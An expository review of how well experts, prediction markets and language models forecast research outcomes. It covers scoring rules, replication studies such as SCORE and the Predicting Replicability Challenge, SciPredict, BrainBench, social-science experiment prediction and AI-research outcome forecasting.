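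Finally, the proof assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956. Forecasts about research can easily affect it, because a promising forecast may attract good staff. Suppose a project has a 20% chance of success if the published forecast is 0%, and each percentage point added to the forecast raises that chance by half a point. Only a forecast of 40% is accurate, because it makes the chance 40%, and its expected Brier score is 0.24. But an assessor who forecasts 0% expects a better (lower) score of 0.20, because the inaccurate forecast discourages people from joining and lowers the chance of success to 20%.

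Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that every strictly proper rule has cases like this. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast almost never matches what the forecaster believes will happen once the forecast is published. In their simulations with a rule equivalent to the Brier score, errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points were common. If the forecast's influence is limited, they can design rules for yes/no questions that make the error arbitrarily small, but they show that this is impossible with more than two outcomes.

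A tester can avoid the problem by keeping the forecasts sealed until the results are in, but a funder who wants to act on the forecasts has to see them earlier. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that if the funder always runs the proposal with the best forecast, no scoring rule reliably secures honest answers. The known remedy, according to *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023), is to sometimes run a proposal that the forecasters expect to do worse.

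## Replication results as known answers

Telling good forecasters from lucky ones takes a hundred or more questions with known answers. Researchers have produced several hundred by replicating published studies, which means testing their claims again in new data. One claim in the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025), a contest for automated forecasters, is that people who perceive more conflict between their goals feel more pressed for time. The original p-value was 0.006, which means that if goal conflict made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least this strong in about 6 studies out of 1,000. To replicate the claim, a second team repeats the procedure with new participants and looks for the same pattern.

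Replication results suit scoring well because the original claim and its statistics are already published, and the replicators set the criterion for success before they see the new data. The usual criterion is a statistically significant effect (a p-value below 0.05) in the same direction as the original. The answer then depends on the new data rather than on a reader's approval.

Replication differs from reproduction, in which someone reruns the original analysis on the original data. Language models can already do part of that work. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), researchers had a language model reanalyse data from 180 studies. It produced no usable estimate for 11. For the rest, it reached the original conclusion 80% of the time but closely matched the original effect size only 24% of the time. Such reanalysis tests whether a model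 can carry out an analysis, whereas forecasting a replication requires a judgement about data the model has never seen.

### What SCORE found

The largest recent set of known answers comes from SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a programme funded by DARPA, the US defence research agency. It began in 2019 and published its main results in 2026. According to The New York Times (2026), Adam Russell, the DARPA manager who proposed it, wanted a kind of credit score for science. The programme's 865 researchers sampled claims from 3,900 social and behavioural science papers published between 2009 and 2018.

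Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, report replications of 164 of these papers. By the usual criterion, a significant effect in the original direction, 49% succeeded. Another 10% found a significant effect in the opposite direction, and 40% found no significant effect. The median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Some shrinkage was likely because the project selected only positive results, and a study that overestimates an effect by chance is more likely to report one. Success rates ranged from 42.5% in economics to 63.1% in education, but with only 13 to 58 papers per discipline, differences of that size could easily be due to chance. A forecaster would therefore probably gain little from knowing the field.

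The success rate rises to 55% (151 of 274) if every claim counts equally. SCORE tested several claims from some papers, and the 49% figure gives each paper the same weight. Suppose one paper has a single tested claim, which fails to replicate, and another has four, of which three replicate. Three of the five claims replicate, or 60%, but the average over the two papers is (0% + 75%)/2 = 37.5%. SCORE's rate is also higher when counted by claim because papers with more tested claims tended to do better.

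If claims from the same paper always succeed or fail together, four of them carry as much information as one, so a tester should count papers. The tester should count claims only if their outcomes are independent. The outcomes are probably partly correlated, so 274 claims provide less information than 274 independent questions would. A tester can avoid the problem by drawing one claim at random from each paper.

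Both figures also describe a selected set of papers. Of 1,500 eligible papers, replicators started on 198 and finished 164. Which papers were replicated depended largely on cost, time and the availability of a suitable team, and the success rate among the other papers may be higher or lower.

### Experts and machines in SCORE

Two teams collected human forecasts for 3,000 of the papers. Replication Markets combined surveys with prediction markets, where traders buy and sell contracts that pay, say, $1 if a claim replicates and nothing if it doesn't. A trader who gives the claim a 70% chance expects to profit by buying at any price below 70 cents, so one can read the final price as the market's probability. The other team, repliCATS, had groups discuss each claim using a structured procedure and then combined their estimates mathematically.

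The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that human forecasts were 76% accurate for Replication Markets and 78% accurate for repliCATS, using the best-performing metric for each method. These figures are the tops of the ranges in *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science*, which gives a median accuracy of 73% for Replication Markets (range 68% to 76%) and 68% for repliCATS (range 59% to 78%). Both methods had a median AUC of 0.76, meaning that a randomly chosen claim that replicated had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen claim that failed about 76% of the time.

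The researchers checked these forecasts against only 37 replications, so the 73% accuracy has a standard error of about 7 points. (The New York Times mentions 132 replications, perhaps because a later version of the analysis covered more.) The forecasts are still very likely better than chance, since their AUC of 0.76 is about three standard errors above the 0.5 that guessing would give.

SCORE's three automated systems did worse, and the Center for Open Science reports that none was consistently effective. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues explain in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (2026) that they designed the systems to predict how human experts would assess a claim. The systems roughly matched the distribution of the experts' judgements but couldn't distinguish claims that replicated from claims that didn't. They relied on simulated traders, knowledge graphs and features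 extracted from papers, so their failure is weak evidence about current language models.

### The Predicting Replicability Challenge

In 2025 the Center for Open Science (COS) invited outside teams to predict whether research claims would replicate. It gave them hundreds of earlier replication outcomes as training data. For each new claim, teams received the text, details of the article and, where available, the effect size and p-value, and they returned a probability of replication. COS withheld the outcomes for the new claims, so no team could look them up. Teams could use any automated method, including language models, so the results cover a mixture of approaches.

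| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Claims scored | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Claims that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Teams whose best entry beat a Brier score of 0.25 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Replication rate, top-rated fifth against bottom-rated fifth | 4 points higher | 78% against 33% | 61% against 29% |

In round 1, every team beat random forecasts, which would score about 0.33 on average, but none beat the 0.25 earned by forecasting 50% for every claim. About half of the claims replicated whether the teams had given them high or low probabilities.

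COS then released the 132 outcomes from round 1 for training, and forecasts improved modestly in round 2. *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, a preprint on the first two rounds, reports that the median AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.66 and the median accuracy from 51% to 63%. COS notes that round 2 forecasts still centred on about 0.5 for claims that failed to replicate and about 0.6 for claims that replicated, so the two groups overlapped heavily.

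In round 3, only eight of the 15 teams beat 0.25, and several did much worse. The teams still separated strong claims from weak ones nearly as well as before, so the Center for Open Science attributes more of the decline to calibration. The claims with the highest forecasts replicated far less often than predicted.

One possible cause is a change in the base rate. Slightly more than half the claims replicated in each of the first two rounds, and the teams may have expected the same again. Stating every probability ten points too high worsens an otherwise well-calibrated forecaster's Brier score by only 0.01. That could move a team from 0.245 to 0.255, past the 0.25 line, but it can't explain the worst scores. A second possible cause is that the claims came from a new source, the Replicability Project: Health Behavior, whereas the earlier ones came from SCORE. Patterns that a system learned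 from SCORE's claims may not hold for the new ones.

The third round was also small, and replicators had finished testing only 41 of its 46 claims. If the true replication rate had been 54%, a sample of 41 would still show a rate of 46% or less about one time in five. The gap between 61% and 29% is uncertain too, because a fifth of 41 claims is about eight.

All these figures overstate the teams' performance, because COS reports each team's best entry, which it could identify only after the outcomes were known. In round 1, a team could submit up to three sets of forecasts. If each of three sets has an even chance of beating 0.25 and their errors are independent, at least one will beat it 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³). Entries from one team usually resemble each other, so the real advantage is smaller, but it is largest on a short test like round 3. The round 1 result is also worse than it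 first appears, because even the best entries failed. In round 2, every team's best entry beat 0.25, but when all the models are counted, "nearly all" did, according to the preprint.

The Center for Open Science has promised a more thorough analysis for autumn 2026, including a comparison with SCORE's automated systems.

### Three smaller tests

In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) had researchers trade on whether well-known experiments in social psychology and decision-making would replicate. The average market price implied that 70% would replicate, but only 57% (16 of 28) did. The price was on the right side of 50% for 18 experiments, whereas predicting success every time would have been right for 16. The markets' Brier score was 0.22, compared with 0.245 for a constant forecast of 57%.

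The correlation between price and outcome was 0.43, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.69, so the markets could be nearly uninformative or very good predictors. The correlation was 0.08 in the first batch of 12 studies and 0.56 in the second batch of 16, but this difference could also be due to chance. The study is more useful when combined with earlier work. Chandrashekar and colleagues cite pooled data from previous replication markets, which had a correlation of 0.58, were right 73% of the time and overestimated the replication rate by 14 percentage points. The new results are consistent with prices being informative but too optimistic, although most of the evidence for this comes from the older markets.

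Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, tested whether people and software agents forecast replication results better together. In April 2023 they ran prediction markets on 30 SCORE claims, five from each of six fields. In these hybrid markets, researchers traded alongside agents trained on the outcomes of 402 earlier replications. They also ran markets with only agents and, in three of the fields, with only people. They conclude that the hybrid markets matched or outperformed the agent-only markets except in a few cases.

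Their published prices make it possible to calculate Brier scores for all 30 claims together. The hybrid markets score 0.246 and the agents alone 0.249. Since 17 of the claims replicated, a constant forecast of 57% would also have scored 0.246. The agents alone gave every claim a price between 0.61 and 0.76, so they predicted success for all 30. In a public review of the paper, Chocolate Lobster, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PREreview of Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, object that beating such a forecaster is weak evidence for hybrid markets. (The first name is a pseudonym.)

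They also object to rankings that rest on five claims per field. In sociology, for instance, the average absolute error was 0.536 for people alone and 0.424 for the hybrid markets. Nearly all of that gap comes from one claim, which replicated even though the human traders had priced it at 0.23. Without that claim, the errors would be 0.478 and 0.473.

Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, had four language models answer each study's questions as if they were participants, rather than asking them for forecasts. They generated 1,000 sets of answers and ran the statistical test on them. A significant effect in the original direction counted as a prediction that the study would replicate. They compared these predictions with the results of 14 studies from Many Labs 2, a large replication project, of which nine had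 replicated and five had not.

Their headline result is an F1 score of 77% for a small open model, Mistral 7B. F1 combines the share of predicted successes that were correct with the share of actual successes that the model predicted. At the randomness setting that produced this score, the model gave usable answers for only 11 studies, and the reported figures imply that it was right on eight. Always predicting success would have been right on seven and earned an F1 of 78%. Eight out of 11 is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 39% to 94%. Scores also depended on the randomness setting, with GPT-4o's F1 varying from 36% to 67% across three settings. Many Labs 2 had published its results in 2018, so the answers could have been in the models' training data.

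A test of this size can detect a forecaster who is almost always right or almost always wrong, but it can't distinguish a moderately good forecaster from one who knows only the base rate. On the evidence so far, most forecasters of replications are at best moderately good.

### How much noise the answers contain

The Brier score is computed as if each replication result were the truth, but "it replicated" can mean different things. In a hypothetical case built from the medians in SCORE, an original study with 206 participants reports a correlation of 0.25, and a replication with 545 participants finds 0.10.

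| Criterion | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The replication is significant in the same direction | p = 0.02 | Success |
| The original effect lies within the replication's 95% interval | 0.25 lies outside 0.02 to 0.18 | Failure |
| The replication's effect lies within the original's 95% interval | 0.10 lies outside 0.12 to 0.37 | Failure |
| The two studies together show a significant effect | Correlation of 0.14, p = 0.0001 | Success |

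The verdicts differ because the criteria measure different things. The new data suggest that an effect exists but is much smaller than the original study reported. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 criteria to SCORE's replications, and the success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% depending on the criterion. A forecaster whose probabilities averaged 50% would look far too optimistic under one criterion and far too pessimistic under another. The forecast question therefore has to specify the criterion, and a good score under one doesn't guarantee a good score under the rest.

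A replication can also miss an effect that exists. A study's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. SCORE's replications had a median power of 99.6% to detect effects as large as the original studies reported. But if the true correlation is 0.10, a replication with 545 participants will reach significance only about 65% of the time.

Noise in replication results limits how well anyone can score. Suppose three quarters of published findings are real, with a correlation of 0.10, and the rest have no effect. Replications would succeed for 65% of the real findings and 2.5% of the others, giving an overall success rate of 49%, the same as SCORE's. An assessor who knew which findings were real could do no better than forecast those two rates, for an expected Brier score of 0.177. COS's target for useful automated forecasts is 0.20. The 0.177 is only an illustration,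 because real effects vary in size and an assessor who knew the sizes would do better. But part of the gap between the best systems and a perfect score is probably due to noise in the answers rather than a lack of skill.

Vu and Faridani (2026), in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, estimate that a single failed replication is weak evidence against a finding. They consider a finding in experimental economics with a p-value of 0.05, and a replication with the same number of participants. They estimate that the replication has a one-in-four chance of succeeding. Before the replication, the chance that the true effect is close to zero is 16%. A success lowers that chance to 2%, but a failure raises it only to 21%, because replications often fail even when the effect is real.

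A replication's chance of success also depends on the sample size the replicators choose. Vu and Faridani estimate that the sample-size rules in three large replication projects raised the success rate by 30% to 36% compared with repeating each study at its original size. A forecaster who doesn't know the planned sample size therefore lacks information needed to estimate the chance of success.

Conditions may also have changed between the two studies. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 study of US political behaviour that used President Obama as a stimulus. Someone repeating it today could use Obama again, or the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country, and the results might differ. If the replication fails, the original claim may still have been true in 2009.

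Random errors in replication results worsen all forecasters' scores but don't favour any forecaster in the long run, so a tester mainly needs more questions to compensate. Systematic errors do more harm. If replications in one field regularly fail because the materials are out of date, a forecaster can gain points by learning that pattern, and the score then partly measures knowledge of replicators' difficulties. A successful replication can also mislead, since both studies may share a faulty measure. The forecaster is predicting whether a second team will get a significant result, which is related to, but different from, whether the claim is true.

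### From finished findings to proposals

Forecasting a replication is similar in form to forecasting the result of a proposal. The traders in the 28-study test could read the replicators' plans, and they predicted the results before the replicators had completed the studies. Like the traders, someone judging a proposal has to ask whether the sample is large enough and whether the expected effect is plausible. The markets' overoptimism is probably relevant too, since a reader who trusts published claims too readily may also trust a confident plan.

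But a finished study has a result, and a forecaster can learn a great deal from it. Vu and Faridani built a forecast that uses only the original studies' statistics. They first estimated how large the true effects in a field tend to be, correcting for journals' preference for significant results. For each finding, they then worked out which true effects could plausibly have produced its p-value, and averaged the chance that the planned replication would succeed over those effects. On 70 studies this method had a Brier score of 0.216, compared with 0.220 for prediction markets in which the traders were researchers who could read the papers. It did better than the markets in economics (0.188 against 0.226) and worse in social science (0.217 against 0.190), but overall the two were about equally accurate, since the difference is too small to mean much.

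A cruder rule, based only on the original p-value, also predicts replication fairly well. In the pooled data that Chandrashekar and colleagues cite, 74% of findings with an original p-value below 0.005 replicated, compared with 28% of those above it. A system could use this rule to forecast replications respectably without considering the idea, the method or the theory, but it could not use the rule on a proposal, which has no such p-value.

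In the earlier example, a team proposes to halve the rate at which a model abandons correct answers. An assessor of the finished finding would know that the rate fell from 40% to 24% on 1,000 questions, and would only have to judge whether another team would see a similar fall. An assessor of the proposal has to judge whether the rate will fall at all, and whether the team will carry out the plan competently. Replicators, by contrast, follow a procedure that has already produced a positive result.

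Base rates of success may also differ, because replication projects mostly test positive published findings, whereas proposals include ideas that never work and never reach a journal. A system that learned from SCORE to put the chance of success at about half could be badly miscalibrated on a funder's applications. If only two in ten proposals succeeded and the system's forecasts were all 30 points too high, the penalty would be 0.09, compared with 0.01 for a ten-point error.

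A tester can make forecasting a replication more like assessing a proposal by withholding the original study's effect sizes and p-values and giving the forecaster only the hypothesis and the replication plan. Any remaining skill would have to come from judging the idea and the method, or from recognising the study. The forecaster would still know that the claim came from a set of positive published results, information that an assessor of a new proposal doesn't have.

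## Predicting experiments in the natural and social sciences

In tests on new experiments, forecasters don't have an original result, which is the biggest help in predicting replications. A tester describes to a model what researchers did in a finished study, withholds the results and asks what they found. For example, the tester might describe an experiment that gave some families housing vouchers and ask whether the vouchers raised or lowered employment. Researchers have run such tests on the natural and social sciences and, more recently, on AI research, as in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026).

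The task is similar to assessing a proposal, but probably somewhat easier. Scientists usually write up their methods after they know the results, and they may describe most carefully the measurements that turned out to matter. The test also includes only finished experiments, so the forecaster doesn't have to judge whether the team will carry out its plan.

### Choosing the real abstract

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo et al., 2024) introduced BrainBench, an early test of this kind. Each question pairs the abstract of a recent neuroscience paper with an altered version that has the same background and method but a different result. Neuroscientists and language models had to pick the real one. The models were more accurate than the experts, and a model tuned on the neuroscience literature did better still.

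The testers inferred each model's choice instead of asking for a prediction in words. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) explains that they measured each version's perplexity, a number that is higher when a text is harder for the model to predict, and counted the version with the lower perplexity as the model's choice. In one example, the two versions have perplexities of 1.459 and 2.173, so the first counts as the choice.

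It is unclear what high scores on BrainBench measure. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* also reports that models trained entirely on backwards text excelled at it too. These models have probably learned which methods, terms and findings tend to occur together, rather than how to follow an argument from method to result as a neuroscientist would. Those patterns can carry information about the brain, and a model that uses them to identify the true result is in a sense predicting it. But they could also let a model detect that an altered sentence is worded slightly oddly, which wouldn't help it judge a proposal.

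Choosing between two abstracts is also easier than assessing a proposal. Random guessing is right half the time, and one of the abstracts always gives the correct result, which someone assessing a proposal doesn't have.

### SciPredict

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) made the task much harder. Its 405 questions come from experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, all from papers that first appeared after 31 March 2025. For each paper, a specialist described the experimental set-up and the measurements, then wrote a question about the outcome. The descriptions are detailed; for example, one gives the angle of the laser beams in a compact source of cold rubidium atoms. Other specialists reviewed every question and removed any whose answer was already in the description. The work took 7,380 hours and cost $336,000, or about 18 hours and $830 per question.

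About 40% of the questions are multiple choice, with three or four options. Another 32% require a free-form answer, which a language model marks against a list of points written by a specialist. The remaining 28% require a number, which counts as correct if it falls within a range the specialist considers acceptable.

Sehwag and colleagues tested 15 models with web search switched off. Scale AI, the data company that led the project, lists the models' overall accuracy in the leaderboard on its *SciPredict* page.

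| Developer | Models and accuracy |
|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro 25.3%, Gemini 3 Flash 22.2%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 17.0% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 23.1%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 22.6%, Claude Opus 4.1 22.2% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 20.6%, o3-mini 19.8%, o3 17.9%, o4-mini 16.2% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3 19.2% |
| Meta | Llama 3.3 70B 18.2%, Llama 3.1 8B 14.7% |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 32B 17.0%, Qwen 3 235B 16.6% |

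Human experts answering questions in their own fields got about 20% right. They scored 26% in physics and 23% in biology but only 9% in chemistry. With 405 questions, a score near 20% has a standard error of about two points, so even Gemini 3 Pro's lead over the experts could be partly luck.

Missing knowledge doesn't seem to be the main reason for the low scores. Sehwag and colleagues turned the background facts for each experiment into separate questions, and Claude Opus 4.5 answered 95% of them correctly. Adding those facts to the prompt still raised the models' accuracy by about three points on average. When the models wrote their own background notes, most of them did worse than with no notes. Apparently, the models could supply most of the relevant facts when asked but had trouble picking out the ones that mattered.

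The newest of these models date from late 2025, so the scores may understate what current systems can do. Across the 15 models, accuracy on SciPredict correlated at 0.46 with accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Models that improve on such exams may also improve on SciPredict, but exam scores account for only about a fifth of the variance in SciPredict accuracy. A newer model's training data may also include the source papers, in which case a higher score could reflect memory.

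### Knowing which predictions to trust

Sehwag and colleagues also asked each forecaster to rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict the outcome without running the experiment. The table gives accuracy at each rating, with the number of questions in brackets. The models' figures are averages over three runs.

| Forecaster's own rating | Experts | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
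| 1 (impossible without the experiment) | 3% (65) | 10% (15) | – |
| 2 | 6% (135) | 21% (123) | 9% (64) |
| 3 | 12% (49) | – | 16% (31) |
| 4 | 27% (107) | 31% (142) | 23% (301) |
| 5 (very feasible) | 76% (49) | 25% (125) | 34% (7) |

The experts' accuracy ranged from about 3% to 76% depending on the rating they gave, and reached 80% when they had the background facts. The paper's headline range of 5% to 80% is based on these results. Sehwag and colleagues report that the models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever rating the models gave.

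This difference matters more than average accuracy to someone choosing experiments. Suppose a laboratory planned to run all 405 experiments. The experts gave their top rating to 49 of them and predicted 37 of those correctly. They were right on 45 of the other 356. The laboratory could therefore accept the experts' predictions for the 49, knowing that about one in four would be wrong, and spend its money on the rest. With a model that is right 20% of the time at every rating, the laboratory could not safely skip any experiment, and raising the model's accuracy to 26% at every rating would hardly help.

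The contrast is less stark than the summary suggests. GPT-5.2's accuracy rises with its rating. It also rises with its stated confidence, from 8% at level 2 to 24% at level 4. Its ratings are of limited use mainly because it gave the same rating to three quarters of the questions. The summary fits other models better. Qwen 3 235B gave its highest confidence rating to about 312 questions and got 17% of them right.

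The experts' advantage also depends on what they are asked. Their accuracy rose only from 12% on the answers they were least confident in to 30% on those they were most confident in. The 76% figure comes from 49 questions, so their true accuracy on such questions could plausibly be between 62% and 85%.

A rating of 4 out of 5 isn't a probability, so the ratings show something closer to discrimination than to calibration, the term Sehwag and colleagues use for all this.

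The models were also more accurate on questions that the experts had given higher ratings. Claude Opus 4.5 was right on 12% of the questions rated 1 and 48% of those rated 5. So some outcomes are easier for both people and models to predict, but the experts were much better than the models at recognising which.

On BrainBench, by contrast, models were more often right when they were more confident. The two tests measured confidence differently, which may explain part of the disagreement. The BrainBench researchers calculated it from the gap in perplexity between the two abstracts, whereas Sehwag and colleagues asked the models to rate their own confidence. A model's internal probabilities may contain information that its stated ratings lack, but developers often don't give outsiders access to them.

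### Experiments on people

Language models have had much better results in the social sciences. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans for their 2024 Stanford working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. In a survey experiment, researchers show different texts to randomly chosen groups and compare the groups' answers. Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate how Americans would answer after reading each text, and used the difference between the simulated groups as the prediction.

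Across 476 effects, the predicted and actual differences had a correlation of 0.85, which equalled or beat the accuracy of human forecasters. The correlation was 0.90 for studies that were unpublished when GPT-4 was trained, so memorised results are unlikely to explain the accuracy.

In the final version, published in *Nature* as *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) again report strong correlations, now for 469 effects, including some from studies that were not public before the training cutoff. But they found that the predictions systematically overestimated effect sizes. Correlations were lower in a second set of 15 megastudies, large experiments that test many interventions at once. The interventions in a megastudy often share a goal and may have similar effects, which would make them harder to rank. Pooled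 expert forecasts did about as well as the models on these megastudies.

*Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 with 119 researchers on a single large experiment. The 7,665 participants each saw a man or woman respond to an incident at work, with or without anger, and rated that person on six traits, such as competence and warmth. GPT-4 and the researchers had to predict how much anger changed each rating for each combination of the participant's gender and the rated person's gender, 24 effects in all.

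The average of 50 GPT-4 forecasts correlated at 0.89 with the results, compared with 0.87 for the researchers' average and 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5. Averaging helped both GPT-4 and the researchers, as the median correlation was 0.79 for a single GPT-4 forecast and 0.67 for a single researcher. GPT-4's lead would therefore have been larger against individual experts, which is the comparison SciPredict makes.

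The 24 effects contain less information than 24 independent results would. Gender mattered little, and Lippert and colleagues note that the high correlations come largely from differences between the six traits. A forecaster who knew only that angry people seem more out of control and less warm would have predicted much of the pattern. The researchers wrongly expected a backlash against angry women, which was the part of the experiment most in doubt, yet their correlation was still 0.87.

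Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, moved from surveys to behaviour in real settings, such as whether job training raises income. They used a Claude model to extract 1,261 conclusions from 276 papers in leading economics journals. For each conclusion, they gave a GPT model a description of the experiment and had it choose between the true conclusion, its reverse and no relationship. GPT-4o was right 78% of the time when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it didn't.

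The base rate is again a fairer comparison than random guessing, which would be right a third of the time. If most of the published interventions worked as their designers hoped, always predicting success would score far above that.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly shows how consistent its answers are, but they can be consistently wrong. Chen and colleagues asked each question 20 times. The model was right almost every time on 71% of the conclusions and wrong almost every time on 18%. Suppose a tester used the share of repeats that agree as the model's probability, and the repeats agreed on one wrong option in nearly all of that 18%. The tester would then record a probability near 100% for about 89% of the conclusions, but the model would be right on only about 80% of those (71 out of 89).

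Chen and colleagues suggest that complex social issues such as ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas explain many of the failures. Their evidence is weak, because the topic and tone of a conclusion together accounted for at most 8% of the variation in accuracy. Most of the reasons for the failures remain unknown.

### Why the scores differ so much

Models score 78% on field experiments and 25% on SciPredict. People may be easier to predict than molecules, but the two tests differ in too many other ways to infer this from the scores.

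The answer format has a large effect. Without the background facts, accuracy on SciPredict breaks down as follows.

| Forecaster | Multiple choice | Free-form | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 27% | 22% | 9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 29% | 17% | 13% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22% | 11% | 9% |

These columns contain different questions, so the multiple-choice ones might be easier. To check this, Sehwag and colleagues removed the options from the multiple-choice questions to make them free-form. Nearly all the models were less accurate on the free-form versions, which covered the same experiments. The options help because a model can compare them and pick the most plausible instead of having to come up with the result itself. A proposal rarely comes with a list of possible outcomes that includes the right one, so multiple-choice scores probably overstate how well a model would predict what the proposed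 research would find.

Yet 27% and 29% are poor scores even for multiple choice, because a random guess among three or four options is right 25% to 33% of the time if only one option is correct. Some questions may have several correct options, which makes guessing harder. The experts may have shown more skill on the numerical questions, where they scored 9%, because a random number would rarely fall within the accepted range.

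Specialists probably did barely better than chance in their own fields because of how the questions were chosen. Reviewers checked that each question was suitably difficult and that the wrong options followed from reasonable but mistaken assumptions. Someone who reasons sensibly from what is already known will therefore often pick one of the wrong options.

Selecting difficult questions can greatly lower a forecaster's score. Suppose a laboratory runs 100 experiments, of which 80 turn out as any specialist would expect and 20 are surprises. A forecaster who gets all 80 expected results and four of the surprises right has an accuracy of 84%, but would score 20% on a test that included only the surprises. A funder can't rely on either score as a guide to its own proposals, which will have a different mix of predictable and surprising outcomes. Chen and colleagues did not seek out difficult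 questions, and GPT-4o found most of theirs easy.

The tests also differ in how precise an answer they require. Chen and colleagues asked only about direction and removed any numbers from the conclusions, so a 30% increase in income became an increase in income. Knowing the direction is enough to decide whether an intervention does more good than harm, but not whether it is worth its cost.

The survey experiments did involve the size of effects, but a correlation can be high even when the predicted sizes are wrong. Suppose five interventions raise a test score by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 points, and a model predicts 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. Every prediction is twice the true effect, yet the correlation is a perfect 1, because correlation measures only how closely the predictions and results follow a straight line. The model's average squared error is 11. A forecaster who predicted 3 points for every intervention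 would have an average squared error of only 2, without knowing which intervention works best.

The model's predictions are ideal for choosing the best of the five interventions but misleading for most other decisions. A funder who requires a gain of at least 4 points would approve four interventions, though only two would meet that requirement. A team that used the doubled predictions to plan its next study would recruit a quarter of the participants it needed, so its chance of detecting the effect would be about 29%, not the 80% it expected.

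Lippert and colleagues also collected forecasts from students, who in one group did better than the researchers and GPT-4 by correlation but worse by squared error. The students' average forecasts had a correlation of 0.92 with the results, the highest of the three. But their average squared error was 0.13, compared with 0.02 for the researchers and 0.03 for GPT-4. This means the students were typically off by about 0.36 standard deviations and the researchers by about 0.14.

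If a model always predicts twice the true effect, a user can halve its predictions. But the user needs results from similar experiments to learn the right correction, and a correction that works for survey experiments may not work for field experiments or chemistry.

Even a corrected estimate of an effect doesn't give the probability that a project will reach its target. For the team that hoped to halve its failure rate to 20%, a forecaster who is good at predicting direction could say with some confidence that the rate will fall, and the result of 24% would confirm this. But the funder wants to know how likely the rate is to reach 20%, which requires a good estimate of the size of the effect and a realistic range of uncertainty around it.

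## Predicting which AI research ideas will work

Researchers test most new AI methods on shared benchmarks and publish the scores beside those of older methods, so there are many known results to check predictions against. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues turned such results into about 7,600 forecasting questions. Each question asks which of two ideas, such as two ways of getting a language model to break its safety rules, will do better on a set of benchmarks.

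The answers come from papers at leading AI conferences. A language model extracted the competing ideas and their scores from each paper, then wrote a summary of each idea that left out the results. Papers often describe older methods briefly and perhaps unfairly, so the model summarised each older method from the paper that introduced it. Wen and colleagues paired ideas only within one paper, because two papers may use different data or settings. An idea won if it did better on most of the benchmarks, for example four out of five. The team dropped ties and pairs with fewer than three benchmarks.

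They used 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing. Every test pair contains at least one idea published after 1 June 2024, the training cutoff of their main model, GPT-4.1. Sixteen students checked the test pairs against the original papers and earned a bonus for catching each other's mistakes. The most common mistake was reading a measure backwards, such as treating a high attack success rate as good for a defence. The share of wrong labels fell from 11% in the first round of cross-checking to 2.5% in the fourth, so wrong labels probably lower a good forecaster's score by only a few points.

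The forecasting system combined a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned (trained further) on the training pairs with a search tool that found and summarised related papers from before June 2024.

| Test | Fine-tuned system | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1,585 published pairs | 77% | About 51% for GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning |
| 45 pairs on language-model topics | 64.4% | 48.9% for a majority vote of five experts |
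| 33 pairs from unpublished projects | 63.6% | None |

The gain came from training the model only to name the winner. When Wen and colleagues instead trained GPT-4.1 to write out its own reasoning before answering, it scored just 48%.

### Order effects and small samples

Wen and colleagues describe the models without fine-tuning as no better than random guessing, but their scoring rule makes 50% harder to reach than if they had asked about each pair once. Because language models often favour whichever option comes first, the researchers asked about each pair twice, in both orders, and counted it as correct only if the model picked the winner both times. A forecaster who guesses independently each time gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of pairs right, and one who always picks the first idea scores zero.

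To interpret a score of 51%, a reader therefore also needs to know how often the model contradicted itself. If GPT-4.1 never did, it had almost no skill. If it contradicted itself on 20 of every 100 pairs, it was right on 51 of the other 80, or 64%. A user who tossed a coin for the contradictory pairs would then be right about 61% of the time.

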